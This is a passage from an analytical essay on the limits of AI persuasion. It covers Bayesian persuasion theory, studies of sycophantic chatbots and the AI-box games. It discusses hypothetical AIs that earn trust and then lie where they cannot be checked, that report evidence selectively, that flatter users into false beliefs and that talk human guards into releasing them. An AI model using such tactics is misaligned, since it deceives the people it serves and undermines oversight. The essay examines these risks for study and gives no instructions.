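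Bayes' rule shows why this could work on a sensible person. Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal. The politician estimates from the AI's record that it would make such an accusation 99% of the time if the adviser were disloyal and 1% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 99, and the politician's credence should rise to 84%. A single sentence from the AI would then have changed the politician's belief by more than the average change in any of the persuasion experiments.

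The AI's record consists mostly of cases in which it had no reason to lie, so the record may be no evidence of its honesty in the one case where it has a reason. If the AI would accuse the adviser whether or not the accusation was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the politician should stay at 5%.

The politician can allow for this in advance. If they think there is a 10% chance that the AI would make the accusation regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio drops from 99 to about 9. Their credence then rises only to 32%, which is a reason to investigate but not to fire anyone. So even slight suspicion gives substantial protection. The post's counterargument is that distrustful people will work more slowly and lose out to people who trust their AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check everything, but much less of one for a politician who checks only the few claims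 that would lead to drastic action. Those checks will still fail if the sources all trace back to the same AI.

Sceptics can also say that people notice when a system misleads them and stop trusting it, and some users do notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users say about its sycophancy and found that about 9% of the discussions expressed serious concerns about harm. But people who haven't noticed a problem don't post about it. The listeners in the debating experiments were very poor at telling which persuaders had made false claims, and the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave unusually good ratings.

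How often people notice a false claim probably depends on the kind of claim. Bad advice about a bridge eventually shows up in repair costs. A false accusation of disloyalty may never be exposed, especially if the politician fires the adviser and never speaks to him again. A dishonest system could build its reputation by telling the truth when people can check its claims and lying only when they can't.

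The post accepts that rival systems might expose such lies, but says they may not always want to, or may not have access to the right information. It also suggests that a politician who watched two trusted AIs accuse each other might pick a favourite, or get used to the disagreement and ignore it. One of its proposed safeguards is to stop copies of an AI across a government from sharing a large common memory, so that they can't easily coordinate a story.

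Earned trust has limits even if nobody catches the lie. The post predicts that an AI could convince people of things that are "slightly crazy", but not that 1 + 1 = 3. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a likelihood ratio of 99 would raise the politician's credence in a claim from one in a million to only about one in 10,000. The system would also have to tell the truth nearly all the time to keep its influence, because one exposed lie would make everything it said afterwards less convincing. Trust would therefore let it change only a few beliefs that the person has no independent way to check, but for a head of government those might include beliefs about whom to fire or whether another country is about to attack.

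## What limits does probability theory put on a persuader?

The politician was safer for having asked in advance how likely the AI was to make its accusation if the accusation were false. The same precaution puts a general limit on persuaders. Suppose a listener updates by Bayes' rule and knows how likely the persuader is to send each possible message if a claim is true and if it is false. Then no persuader, however intelligent, can raise the listener's credence in that claim on average, as calculated from the listener's own probabilities.

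### Why the average credence cannot rise

The neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that the town's water contains too much lead. The careless laboratory reports lead with a probability of 0.8 if the water is bad and 0.2 if it is fine. Before the report arrives, the chance that it will find lead is therefore 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.206. Such a report would raise the neighbour's credence to about 0.039, and a clean one would lower it to about 0.0025. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.01 again, because the small chance of a larger rise exactly balances the large chance of a smaller fall.

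The same thing happens with any set of possible messages. Write p for the listener's prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after a message m is

posterior after m = p × (probability of m if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of m)

If we multiply both sides by the overall probability of m and add up over every message the persuader might send, the left side becomes the expected posterior. The right side becomes p, because the probabilities of all the messages if the claim is true add up to 1. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior.

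This limits how often a persuader can produce a large change. Let p be the listener's starting credence, t a high credence such as 0.9, and R the probability that the listener ends up at t or above. Those cases contribute at least t × R to the average final credence, which equals p, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So t × R is at most p, and R is at most p/t. A listener who starts at 0.01 reaches 0.9 with a probability of at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%.

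The limit is much tighter if the claim is false. Raising someone's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 moves their odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 1, an 891-fold increase. A message that does this must be at least 891 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 891). The probability of sending such a message can't exceed 1 if the claim is true, so the persuader's chance of success if it is false is at most 1/891, or about 0.11%. For a starting probability p and a higher target t, the maximum chance is p(1−t) / (t(1−p)).

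Suppose a listener considers each of 100,000 claims 1% likely, and 1,000 of them are true. The best possible persuader could bring the listener to 90% confidence in all 1,000 true claims and in 111 of the 99,000 false ones. It could not do this for more of the false claims, because nine in ten of the claims that a listener is 90% sure of have to be true.

| Starting credence | Highest chance of reaching 0.9 | Highest chance if the claim is false |
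|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 0.011% |

These limits stay the same in a longer conversation, even if the persuader can stop at the best moment, because everything up to that moment can count as one long message. Being able to choose among listeners does help the persuader. If a persuader gave each of a million people separate evidence for a false claim that they considered 1% likely, up to about 1,100 of them could end up 90% sure of it.

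The averages above are what the listener expects, and a persuader who disagrees with the listener will expect a different average. A campaigner who thinks there is a 50% chance that the water is bad expects the laboratory's report to leave the neighbour's credence at about 0.02 on average, twice its starting value. Alonso and Câmara study this kind of disagreement in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. She may expect to gain from running an experiment if their priors differ, but no experiment would help her if they started with the same prior.

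A persuader may expect to change someone's belief without being able to guarantee it. *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) gives conditions under which no investigator can design an experiment that is certain to move a Bayesian's credence in a chosen direction.

Probability theory puts no useful limit on how far a persuader can move a careful listener toward a true claim. Evidence that would be almost impossible if the claim were false can and should raise the listener's probability for it from 0.01 to nearly 1. The theory predicts only that a listener who meets its conditions will rarely lose a true conviction to a false one, not that people will keep their convictions when they talk to a very capable system.

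### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain when the listener fully understands how the evidence was produced. The best-known example is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

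Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a flawed investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

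These figures equal both limits. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, p/t is 0.6, and the limit for innocent defendants is three in seven. No tighter general limit is possible, because this prosecutor would exceed it.

The judge's average credence stays at 0.3, because she ends at 0.5 in 60 cases and at 0 in the other 40. The prosecutor gains because her decision changes at a threshold, and he gives her just enough evidence to reach it. A persuader who wants someone to act, rather than to believe something, can often do the same.

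The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Listening therefore neither helps nor harms her, but it does harm the 30 innocent people she convicts.

The prosecutor has an unusual power that economists call commitment. He can bind himself to an investigation in advance, and he can't hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's real examples include drug trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. A chatbot in a private conversation has usually made no such commitment, which makes it less able to persuade a listener who understands the situation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader without commitment can never gain more than one with it, whatever the rules of the exchange.

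### Cheap talk and suspicious silence

If the prosecutor had no evidence and could only assert things, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge would learn nothing from this and acquit them all. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the better-informed side will then in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a garage wants to replace a customer's brakes a little earlier than the customer would like. The customer can't trust an exact figure for how long the brakes will last, because the garage would understate it. But the customer may be able to trust the garage on whether the brakes need replacing soon or not for years,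 if even the garage wouldn't want to replace nearly new brakes. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), complete honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, but when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the outcome is no better than if the speaker had talked at random.

An AI that would argue for its assigned conclusion whether or not it was true is much like a prosecutor with no evidence. GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount, depending on its instructions. A listener who knows this should ignore how confident the model sounds, because it would sound equally confident if the conclusion were false (a likelihood ratio of 1), and consider only the facts they can check.

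When facts can be checked, a persuader can leave things out but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman under this rule. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, which the seller may show or hide. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden score is 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, so buyers assume that a hidden score is a 1. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything.

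The argument requires the buyer to know that the seller is hiding something. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, points out that it fails if disclosure is costly or the seller may have no information. A seller may then be silent without hiding bad news, and the buyer can't tell such sellers from those who are hiding it. Most conversations with a chatbot are like this, because users rarely know which facts it considered and left out.

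Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything unmentioned is no better than the weakest of these. A listener could treat a persuasive AI the same way. If it offers 37 supporting claims, they are probably the best 37 it could find, and their number supports its position only if a false position would have had fewer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and real persuaders, who can lie but may get caught, fall in between.

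### A coin that only lands heads

All the limits so far depend on the listener knowing how the persuader selects evidence. In a later review of this research, Kamenica (2019) states explicitly that the theory is about decision-makers who understand how information is generated. If the listener is wrong about that, the limits can fail completely, even if every message is true.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a listener thinks there is a 99% chance that it is fair and a 1% chance that it is biased to land heads three times in four. The persuader tosses it in another room and announces only the heads. The listener believes the persuader is announcing every toss.

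Heads is 1.5 times as probable with the biased coin (0.75 against 0.5), so each announcement of heads multiplies the listener's odds that the coin is biased by 1.5. After 17 heads the likelihood ratio is about 985, and the listener is 91% sure that the coin is biased. A fair coin takes about 34 tosses on average to produce 17 heads, and the persuader can keep tossing until it does. The persuader therefore succeeds every time without lying, whereas no persuader could succeed more than 0.11% of the time against a listener who understood the procedure.

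A listener who knew that the persuader would keep tossing until there were 17 heads to announce would learn nothing from the announcements and stay at 1%. Also hearing about the 17 omitted tails would reverse the conclusion drawn from the heads alone and make a listener almost certain that the coin was fair, since each tail is twice as probable with a fair coin.

Even a slight suspicion of selective reporting greatly limits the persuader. If the listener starts with a 1% suspicion that the persuader will announce only heads, stopping at 17, the announcements raise their credence that the coin is biased to only about 1.7%. Getting 17 heads in a row is so improbable, even with the biased coin, that selective reporting becomes the better explanation.

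A clever persuader would therefore report some tails. To announce 39 heads and 13 tails, it needs about 78 tosses of the fair coin and hides about 26 tails. That record still brings an unsuspecting listener to 90%, and it looks just like what a biased coin would produce, so a suspicious listener has much less to go on. A highly capable system seems more likely to do this than to report only heads, since it could include whatever concessions make its case look balanced.

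Real listeners clearly don't behave like the unsuspecting one. In the debating experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. If each had multiplied the listener's odds by 1.5, together they would have multiplied the odds by over three million, enough to make almost anyone certain. Listeners' agreement with the policy moved by 13.9 points on average. Agreement with a policy isn't a credence, so the comparison is rough, but people evidently treat a persuader's claims as weak, overlapping or one-sided evidence.

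### A chatbot that tells users they are right

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* applies this reasoning to a chatbot with no conclusion of its own to promote. The simulated user starts with a credence of 0.5 that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round, the user says either that vaccines are safe or that they aren't, with a probability equal to their credence in that opinion. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. It then either honestly reports one of them, chosen at random, or replies sycophantically, supporting whatever the user just said even if it has to invent the evidence.

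The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. For comparison, they cite a study that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of replies from leading models.

With a wholly honest chatbot, this almost never happens. For a falsehood that starts at a probability of 0.5, the general limit on the chance of it happening is 1 in 99, or about 1%. Here the user would need to see at least twelve more misleading pieces of evidence than accurate ones, and the chance of that is under 0.8% however long the conversation lasts.

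A naive user, who is certain that the chatbot picks its evidence honestly and at random, does much worse. The rate of delusion is significantly higher than with an honest chatbot even when one reply in ten is sycophantic, and it reaches one half when every reply is. The conversation then contains no information about vaccines, and users become sure of whichever opinion they voice first. A chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also deludes some users, but fewer.

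Restricting the chatbot to true evidence lowers the rate but doesn't remove the problem. When the user voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it. The user believes the chatbot picks evidence at random, and would expect only 60% of it to support the opinion if the opinion were correct. So as long as the user keeps voicing the false opinion, a wholly sycophantic but truthful chatbot makes it look better supported than a true opinion should be.

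The researchers also simulated informed users, who know how sycophancy works and try to estimate how common it is. These users became deluded far less often, but still significantly more often than users of an honest chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, their rate of delusion fell because the sycophancy became easy to detect. Against informed users, a chatbot that selected which true facts to present was more dangerous than one that made things up, because the selection was harder to detect.

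The title oversells the result for naive users, because most people would not call their reasoning ideal. They apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start with zero credence that the chatbot is flattering them, so no amount of flattery can make them suspect it. Informed users do meet the conditions of the limit. They start by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, so at most 1 in 99 of them, averaged across those levels, can become 99% sure of the falsehood. The rate at a particular level could be higher. The researchers accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but argue that they matter when a billion people use chatbots.

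Real people may not use what they know as well as the simulated informed user. According to the researchers, chat transcripts show that Eugene Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reaches a related result with a slightly different model, in which the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the user's current guess were right. The average credence across many users then stays where it began, while each user becomes steadily surer of a guess. A user who initially gives a false idea a 1% chance therefore has about a 1% chance of ending up convinced of it. Honest evidence would shrink that chance towards zero, so sycophancy does harm, but much less than a persuader with a target could do. The persuader in the coin example convinced such a listener every time. Sycophancy on its own mainly risks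 convincing people of false ideas they already find plausible.

In the same paper's hidden-rule experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. People often guessed something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and a chatbot could support that guess with 8-10-12. Of the people who talked with the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen even numbers. Over three rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the chatbot group and fell by 56.8 in the random-number group, presumably because random numbers kept contradicting people's guesses. People dropped out of the two groups at different rates, so the exact figures are less certain.

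*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong version of the spiralling model. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who began on opposite sides moved closer together, by 0.22 of a standard deviation. They would have moved apart if the chatbot had pushed them further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that participants would move apart.

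A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect, but even it did not leave people further apart than no chat at all, probably because a biased selection of evidence can still contain useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate. A real chatbot usually mentions several considerations at once, including some the user had missed, whereas the simulated one offers a single piece of evidence per round. But these were short conversations about unfamiliar problems, and, as with the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, we can infer little about rare disasters from the average.

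### Listeners with limited minds

The theory also assumes that listeners have unlimited time and memory. An ideal Bayesian already sees every consequence of what they believe, so a proof could never surprise them. Real people need others to point out consequences, and can't check every step of the argument when someone does.

People also forget where they heard things. Suppose the neighbour reads the same laboratory report in four places and mistakes it for four independent reports. Each reading multiplies the odds by 4, so the neighbour's credence rises from 1% to 72%, although a single report justifies just under 4%. A system could cause this error without forging anything, by writing four articles from one source.

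New hypotheses are harder to fit into the theory. Bayes' rule moves credence between possibilities that the listener has already considered. A detective who suspects only the gardener and the butler has no prior for the cousin to update when someone mentions the cousin's debts. *bayesian persuasion*, a forum post by an economist who applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, concedes that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases.

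The detective could set aside some credence, say 0.2, for suspects nobody has thought of yet. The limit would then apply to that whole group, and the chance of becoming 90% sure of any newcomer's guilt would be at most 22%. But the detective would also need to know how often a persuader could build an equally good case against an innocent newcomer. A very capable persuader might always be able to, in which case the quality of the case would be no evidence of guilt. A detective who had only dealt with human persuaders would probably overestimate how much a good case proved.

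Finally, people may not start with a definite credence. Some theorists represent a person's uncertainty as a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and *When Ignorance is Bliss* argues that people with such ranges are occasionally better off ignoring information. For example, someone might be exactly 50% sure that a fair coin landed heads and have no idea whether an obscure theorem is true. A friend who knows both answers truthfully tells them either that "the coin landed heads" and "the theorem is true" are both right or both wrong, or that exactly one of them is right. Either way, the person's view of the coin becomes as vague as their view of the theorem. A persuader could use true statements like these to make someone less clear about a question without giving them any reason to favour either answer. And if a person's credence depends on how the persuader words the question,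 there is no single starting number for a limit to apply to.

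## Is there a ceiling on what words can do to a mind?

Probability theory limits a persuader only when the listener knows how the persuader picks its messages, and real listeners often don't. Any other limit has to come from the listener's mind or the communication channel. At least one such limit exists, because a persuader that could send only a single letter of the alphabet would convince nobody of anything, however intelligent it was. People disagree about where the ceiling is for a long conversation, or for months of them. It could be just above the level of the best human persuaders, or so far above it that their record is a poor guide.

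### Combining the skills of many persuaders

People who think the ceiling is high often argue that a system could combine the skills of the best human persuaders. How much this would help depends on whether different persuaders succeed with different people. Suppose each of twenty persuaders can convince 5% of the population. If each convinces a different 5%, the system could convince everybody. If they all convince the same 5%, combining their skills adds nothing. If their successes are unrelated, the system could convince about 64%.

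Nobody has measured this overlap for convictions. People who joined the Unification Church tended to have weak ties elsewhere, which would probably make them easy for other movements to recruit too. This suggests that the overlap is large. The system would also have to work out which approach to use, and a failed first attempt could put the listener on guard. Some persuaders also succeed because of what they can give, and a system that only writes can't offer a test drive like a car salesman or a salary like an employer.

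On the other hand, software has advantages that no human has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an AI that had only learned to imitate people could surpass them, because it can communicate at high bandwidth and run many copies of itself in parallel. This point is about ability in general, but it applies on a small scale to the debating experiments, in which the AI beat the champions largely because it could write more, and faster.

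Sceptics reply that activities differ in how much room they leave for skill. Two careful children can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could beat either of them, whereas the best chess programs beat every human. The sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, because its results depend so much on luck and on finding the right audience. The debating experiments partly support this view, since the researchers could detect no differences among the elite debaters. But all the debaters typed at human speed, which may have hidden differences in skill.

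A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that human minds should already be good at persuasion because it has helped people survive and have children for a very long time, whereas natural selection never favored skill at advanced mathematics. The reader therefore expects AI to surpass people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. That order may be right, but the argument doesn't establish a ceiling on persuasion. Cheetahs evolved to be fast, yet cars are faster because they aren't limited to muscle and bone.

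### Adults and children

Adults can get small children to believe in Father Christmas, and usually in the family's religion too. The children rarely notice how their parents steer them. If a superintelligent system were as far ahead of an adult as an adult is ahead of a four-year-old, it might be able to steer the adult just as easily.

One forum commenter replied with a challenge: find a two-year-old who hates you and persuade them to eat their vegetables. The adult is far more intelligent, but the child can refuse. Parents find it much easier to convince a small child that Father Christmas is real than to persuade them to eat broccoli, probably because the child has no other explanation for the presents but already firmly dislikes broccoli. So children may be easy to convince mainly because they have few existing beliefs, and less because adults are more intelligent.

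*Slightly super persuasion will do* nearly concedes this. It argues that adults are hard to convert to a religion because they already hold competing ideas, and suggests that a system that found adults too hard to persuade could target children, as religions have done. That might work, but it would take decades, and we would learn little from it about how far the system could change the adults.

Parents also control a child's meals, bedtime, company and most sources of information. Even so, most children give up Father Christmas once their schoolmates tell them the truth. A chatbot has far less control over an adult than a parent has over a child. The analogy is therefore most worrying for questions on which adults, like children, have no settled view and can't check what they hear. A very capable system could probably raise many such questions, some of them important. The analogy gives much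 less reason to expect that the system could talk someone out of a conviction.

### Leaders who changed whole populations

*Slightly super persuasion will do* began as an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that power is roughly an efficient market, in which other people quickly exploit or block any easy route to the top. The author replied that if men such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon could take over a nation, a superintelligent system could too, perhaps by helping a human do it.

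Sceptics say that such leaders depended on circumstances. Hitler was already an experienced speaker in 1928, when the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote. After the Depression began, they won 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932. His skill can't have grown fourteenfold in four years, so most of the change must have come from his audience's situation. He also never won a majority in a free national election, and by the time he ruled the whole country he controlled the police and the radio. Rasputin's influence at the Russian court depended on the imperial couple's belief that he could help their sick son, and it ended when noblemen who did not share that belief murdered him.

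*Slightly super persuasion will do* gives three answers. An AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did through years of failure, or help cause one. It could also back many human candidates at once and drop those who made no progress. Finally, the post argues that luck can't explain everything, because such leaders had an unusually strong desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out.

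The first two answers are good, but they are about gaining power, which requires only enough supporters at the right moment, and not about how far anyone could change one unwilling listener's mind. The third is weaker than it looks. If a thousand ambitious agitators all wrote manifestos and chance brought one of them to power, historians would still find that the winner had planned it for years. The manifestos show that ambition is probably necessary, but we'd need to know how the other 999 differed from the winner to learn how much persuasive skill contributed.

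The friend also argued that societies adapt. A hacker can take over a computer from one minute to the next, whereas people notice strange events and push back. A writer of a prediction-market newsletter saw this on a small scale in 2025. He promised to try hard to answer "no" to a question at the end of a month, and invited a few hundred traders to persuade him to answer "yes". He gave them a 20% chance beforehand, but they succeeded. He credited their combined efforts, which included about $4,000 in pledges to charity and, above all, the persistence of one trader who had a side bet with his son. But he noticed that the harder one side tried to persuade him, the harder the other side pushed back.

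Opposition doesn't always grow in this way. A reader of his account pointed out that peer pressure does the reverse, since each person who starts chanting "drink!" encourages others to join in. People also have to notice persuasion before they can resist it together. They can discuss a speech or an advertisement that everyone has heard, but if a system tells each of a million people something different in private, nobody may see enough to recognise what it is doing. Adaptation is therefore a better reason to doubt that a system could convert a whole society than that it could convert one isolated person, and it will protect a society only if the society adapts faster than the system's methods improve.

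### What passes through a text channel

A text conversation gives the persuader very little information about the listener's brain. Someone who types 40 words a minute for an hour produces 2,400 words, or about 12,000 letters. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the system would receive roughly 12,000 bits. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections between its cells, by a common estimate, so nobody, however intelligent, could reconstruct one from a chat.

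Even a complete description of a brain might not be enough, because brains may be chaotic, like the weather, and tiny errors in the description would soon ruin any detailed prediction. One sceptic compares minds to two computers that show identical pictures on their screens but run different operating systems. An attack that works on one will usually fail on the other, and an outsider can't tell from the picture which system each computer runs.

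These are strong arguments against controlling exactly what someone does, such as making an arm move an inch to the left. They are weaker against persuasion, which doesn't require a detailed prediction. You can predict what a crowd will do when someone shouts "fire" without scanning anyone's brain. A narrow channel doesn't limit the size of a message's effect either. A phone call that says "your daughter is in hospital" can change what a person believes and does for weeks. Those five words have this effect because the listener already loves the daughter and trusts the caller.

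A short message can't give someone a new way of seeing the world if they have none of the ideas it is built from. That takes more text, and a system that talks with someone every day can send as much as they are willing to read. The sceptical argument that too little information can get through is therefore strong for Caplan's ten words but much weaker for a year of conversation.

### Rehearsing on a model of the listener

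With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible strings of ten words. Even if one of them would have the effect the persuader wants, the persuader still has to find it without trying the others on the listener. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests simulating the listener accurately, testing many arguments on the simulation and keeping the ones that work. That would turn persuasion into a search problem, which computers are good at solving.

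No one can make an exact copy of a listener, for the reasons just given, but a rough model might still help. Suppose the effects of different drafts on a listener follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The persuader tests drafts on its model and sends the one that scores best. Its average gain over a random draft is 5 points, times the number of standard deviations by which the best score is expected to exceed the average, times the correlation between the model's predictions and the real effects. That correlation is 1 for a perfect copy and, in this example, 0.3 for the rough model.

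| Drafts tested | Average gain with a perfect copy | Average gain with the rough model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24 points | 7.3 points |

The numbers are invented, but two patterns would hold with other numbers. Each thousandfold increase in drafts adds less than the one before, and an accurate model helps more than a large number of drafts. With these numbers, nine drafts tested on a perfect copy would do about as well as a million tested on the rough model.

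This calculation depends entirely on the bell curve, which makes extremely powerful messages negligibly rare. If a few messages are vastly more powerful than the rest, a long search is much more useful. Believers in superpersuasion usually assume that such messages exist, and sceptics assume that they don't. The measured averages can't show who is right, because researchers have tested only a tiny fraction of possible messages. But even if such messages exist, a rough model is least reliable for messages unlike any it has learned from, so it will often have overestimated the drafts it rates as most powerful.

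A system that talked with millions of real users could also learn which arguments work on which kinds of person, without needing a copy of anyone. How much this would add depends on how much people differ. One sceptic doubts that going beyond about a hundred types of person would make much difference, and the small benefit of personal information in the levers study fits that guess. Another commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* objects that arguments are only part of extraordinary persuasion, because cult leaders seem to change what their followers want. The same commenter admits having no real argument against trying many approaches in a simulation and repeating the ones that succeed.

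### The AI-box games

In 2002, people on internet mailing lists were debating whether to keep a very intelligent AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only by text with a human guard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the AI would talk the guard into releasing it. Others told him that nothing anyone could say would make them release it, so he offered to play the AI himself.

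Under the rules that Yudkowsky published after his first two games, one player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, and they chat by text for at least two hours. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out, so a trick doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but may promise or threaten anything within the story. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. The players may reveal only the result.

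Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He had promised to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if he failed. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he played three more games, won the first and lost the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Others have played since. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, after an earlier loss as the AI. The stakes for the AI win were low, at $20 to play and $40 more for a victory. The next two gatekeepers paid $300 each, with a further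 $750 at stake, and Tuxedage lost to both. A later victory brought the overall record to three wins and three losses, apparently including two wins in five games as the AI. More recently, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* described a game with no money at stake, in which the writer released an AI player who shared their home.

| Player in the role of the AI | Stakes | Result for the AI |
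|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | $10 and $20 | 2 wins |
| Yudkowsky, later games | Offers in the thousands | 1 win, 2 losses |
| Tuxedage, first win as the AI | $20, plus $40 for a win | 1 win |
| Tuxedage, next two games | $300, plus $750 for a win | 2 losses |
| Housemate | None | 1 win |

In these nine games, the AI won all four with low stakes and one of the five with high stakes. If stakes made no difference, all four low-stakes games would be among the five wins about 4% of the time. But the table omits Corwin's games and two of Tuxedage's, and adding one low-stakes loss would raise the 4% to about 10%. The players who risked large sums also differed from the others in other ways. Alexei, one of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, had prepared for over a week and had gotten the rules changed so that he, not the AI, decided what was true in the story.

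The person who released Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game later wrote that they had tried to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see his methods. They doubted that he could beat anyone who had a serious reason outside the game to win. This seems the best reading of the results, but its implications for a real AI aren't obvious. In the game, money gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after becoming convinced that a real guard should release the AI. A real guard would have far more at stake than $5,000, but those stakes would be part of what the AI was arguing about.

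Readers of the results also can't see what persuaded the gatekeepers. In a July 2002 mailing list message, Yudkowsky explained that he kept the conversations secret so that people couldn't read them and decide they would not have been convinced. That is a fair worry, since anyone can feel immune to an argument aimed at someone else. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether a win came from a weakness in the gatekeeper, a weakness in the game, or something that would work in real life.

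The players were also far from typical. Most of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, and all of Tuxedage's, already took the dangers of AI seriously enough to spend an evening on them. People probably also report wins more often than losses, since wins are more surprising. Out of a great many games, Tuxedage knew in 2013 of only one other player who had ever won as the AI, though someone then pointed out another. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

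Both sides in the high-stakes games were poor at predicting themselves. Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of beating one gatekeeper and 85% of beating the other, and lost both times. The gatekeepers had put their risk of losing at 2% and under 1%, but both said afterward that they had come close to losing. Alexei concluded that failing to imagine an argument that would persuade him had been a terrible way to estimate whether one existed. He is right, although having paid $300 for the experience gave the gatekeepers some reason to remember it as impressive.

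In the one case where anyone asked, the change of mind doesn't seem to have lasted. The gatekeeper whom Tuxedage beat later said, "after a fair bit of thought", that they no longer stood by the decision. A temporary change is enough when a guard can release an AI by pressing a button. If an AI had a 1% chance of persuading each guard, it would have a 63% chance of getting past at least one of a hundred guards. But a decision that a person disowns on reflection was never a new conviction. The games are decent evidence that a skilled human can sometimes talk a person out of a resolution within a few hours, but poor evidence about whether beliefs can be changed the same way.

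### Inputs designed to mislead people

Some people who think the ceiling is very high expect a system to bypass argument altogether. They point to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a machine misread them. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a picture of an elephant as a clock. Human brains are also networks that learned from experience, so they might have similar weaknesses.

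Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool a set of image classifiers and then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations pushed people's choices towards the label the researchers had aimed at, and did so more than the same alterations did when turned upside down. The experiment tested only these brief glimpses, which leave little time to look properly.

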